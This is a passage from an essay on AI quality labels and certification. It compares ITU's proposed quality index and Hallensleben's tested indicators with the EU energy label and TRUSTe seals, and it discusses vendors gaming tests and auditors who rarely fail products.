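Supporters of labels can reply that most buyers will never read an assurance case. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, contrasts AI with cars, whose buyers can compare independently measured figures, such as charging speed, that go beyond what the law requires. A company choosing a chatbot for insurance claims has "little more than marketing prose", and its own engineers don't know when a system is good enough to release. ITU therefore suggests a "quality index" for each use, much like Hallensleben's indicators.

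The argument for labels is strong. If buyers can't recognise good software, a company that spends money on making its software fairer can't charge more, and cheaper, worse products will drive it out of the market. The EU's energy label shows that a label can change a market. By 2017, over 90% of the fridges and washing machines sold had a grade of A+ or better, so the EU had to introduce a stricter scale in 2021.

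A fridge's electricity consumption is easy to measure and the buyer pays for it, whereas an AI system's fairness to older applicants is harder to measure and matters to the applicants rather than the buyer. Buyers also reward a seal whether or not it is deserved. Edelman cites research showing that online merchants with seals could charge higher prices without losing customers.

Hallensleben's design would avoid some of TRUSTe's faults, because it relies on tests instead of declarations and has several levels instead of a yes or no. It would also cover one group of uses at a time, which makes it easier to say which harm a test addresses. But vendors could game its automated tests, as they can benchmarks, so the testers would have to hide the questions and keep changing them.

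Buyers should also ask how many products a certifier or auditor has failed. Gerchick and colleagues found that one New York auditor declared tools to have "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A failure rate isn't enough by itself, since TRUSTe rejected 12% of its applicants and the sites it certified were still worse than average. Someone with no stake in the label would also have to periodically test a sample of systems with and without it, and publish the results even if the unlabelled systems did better.
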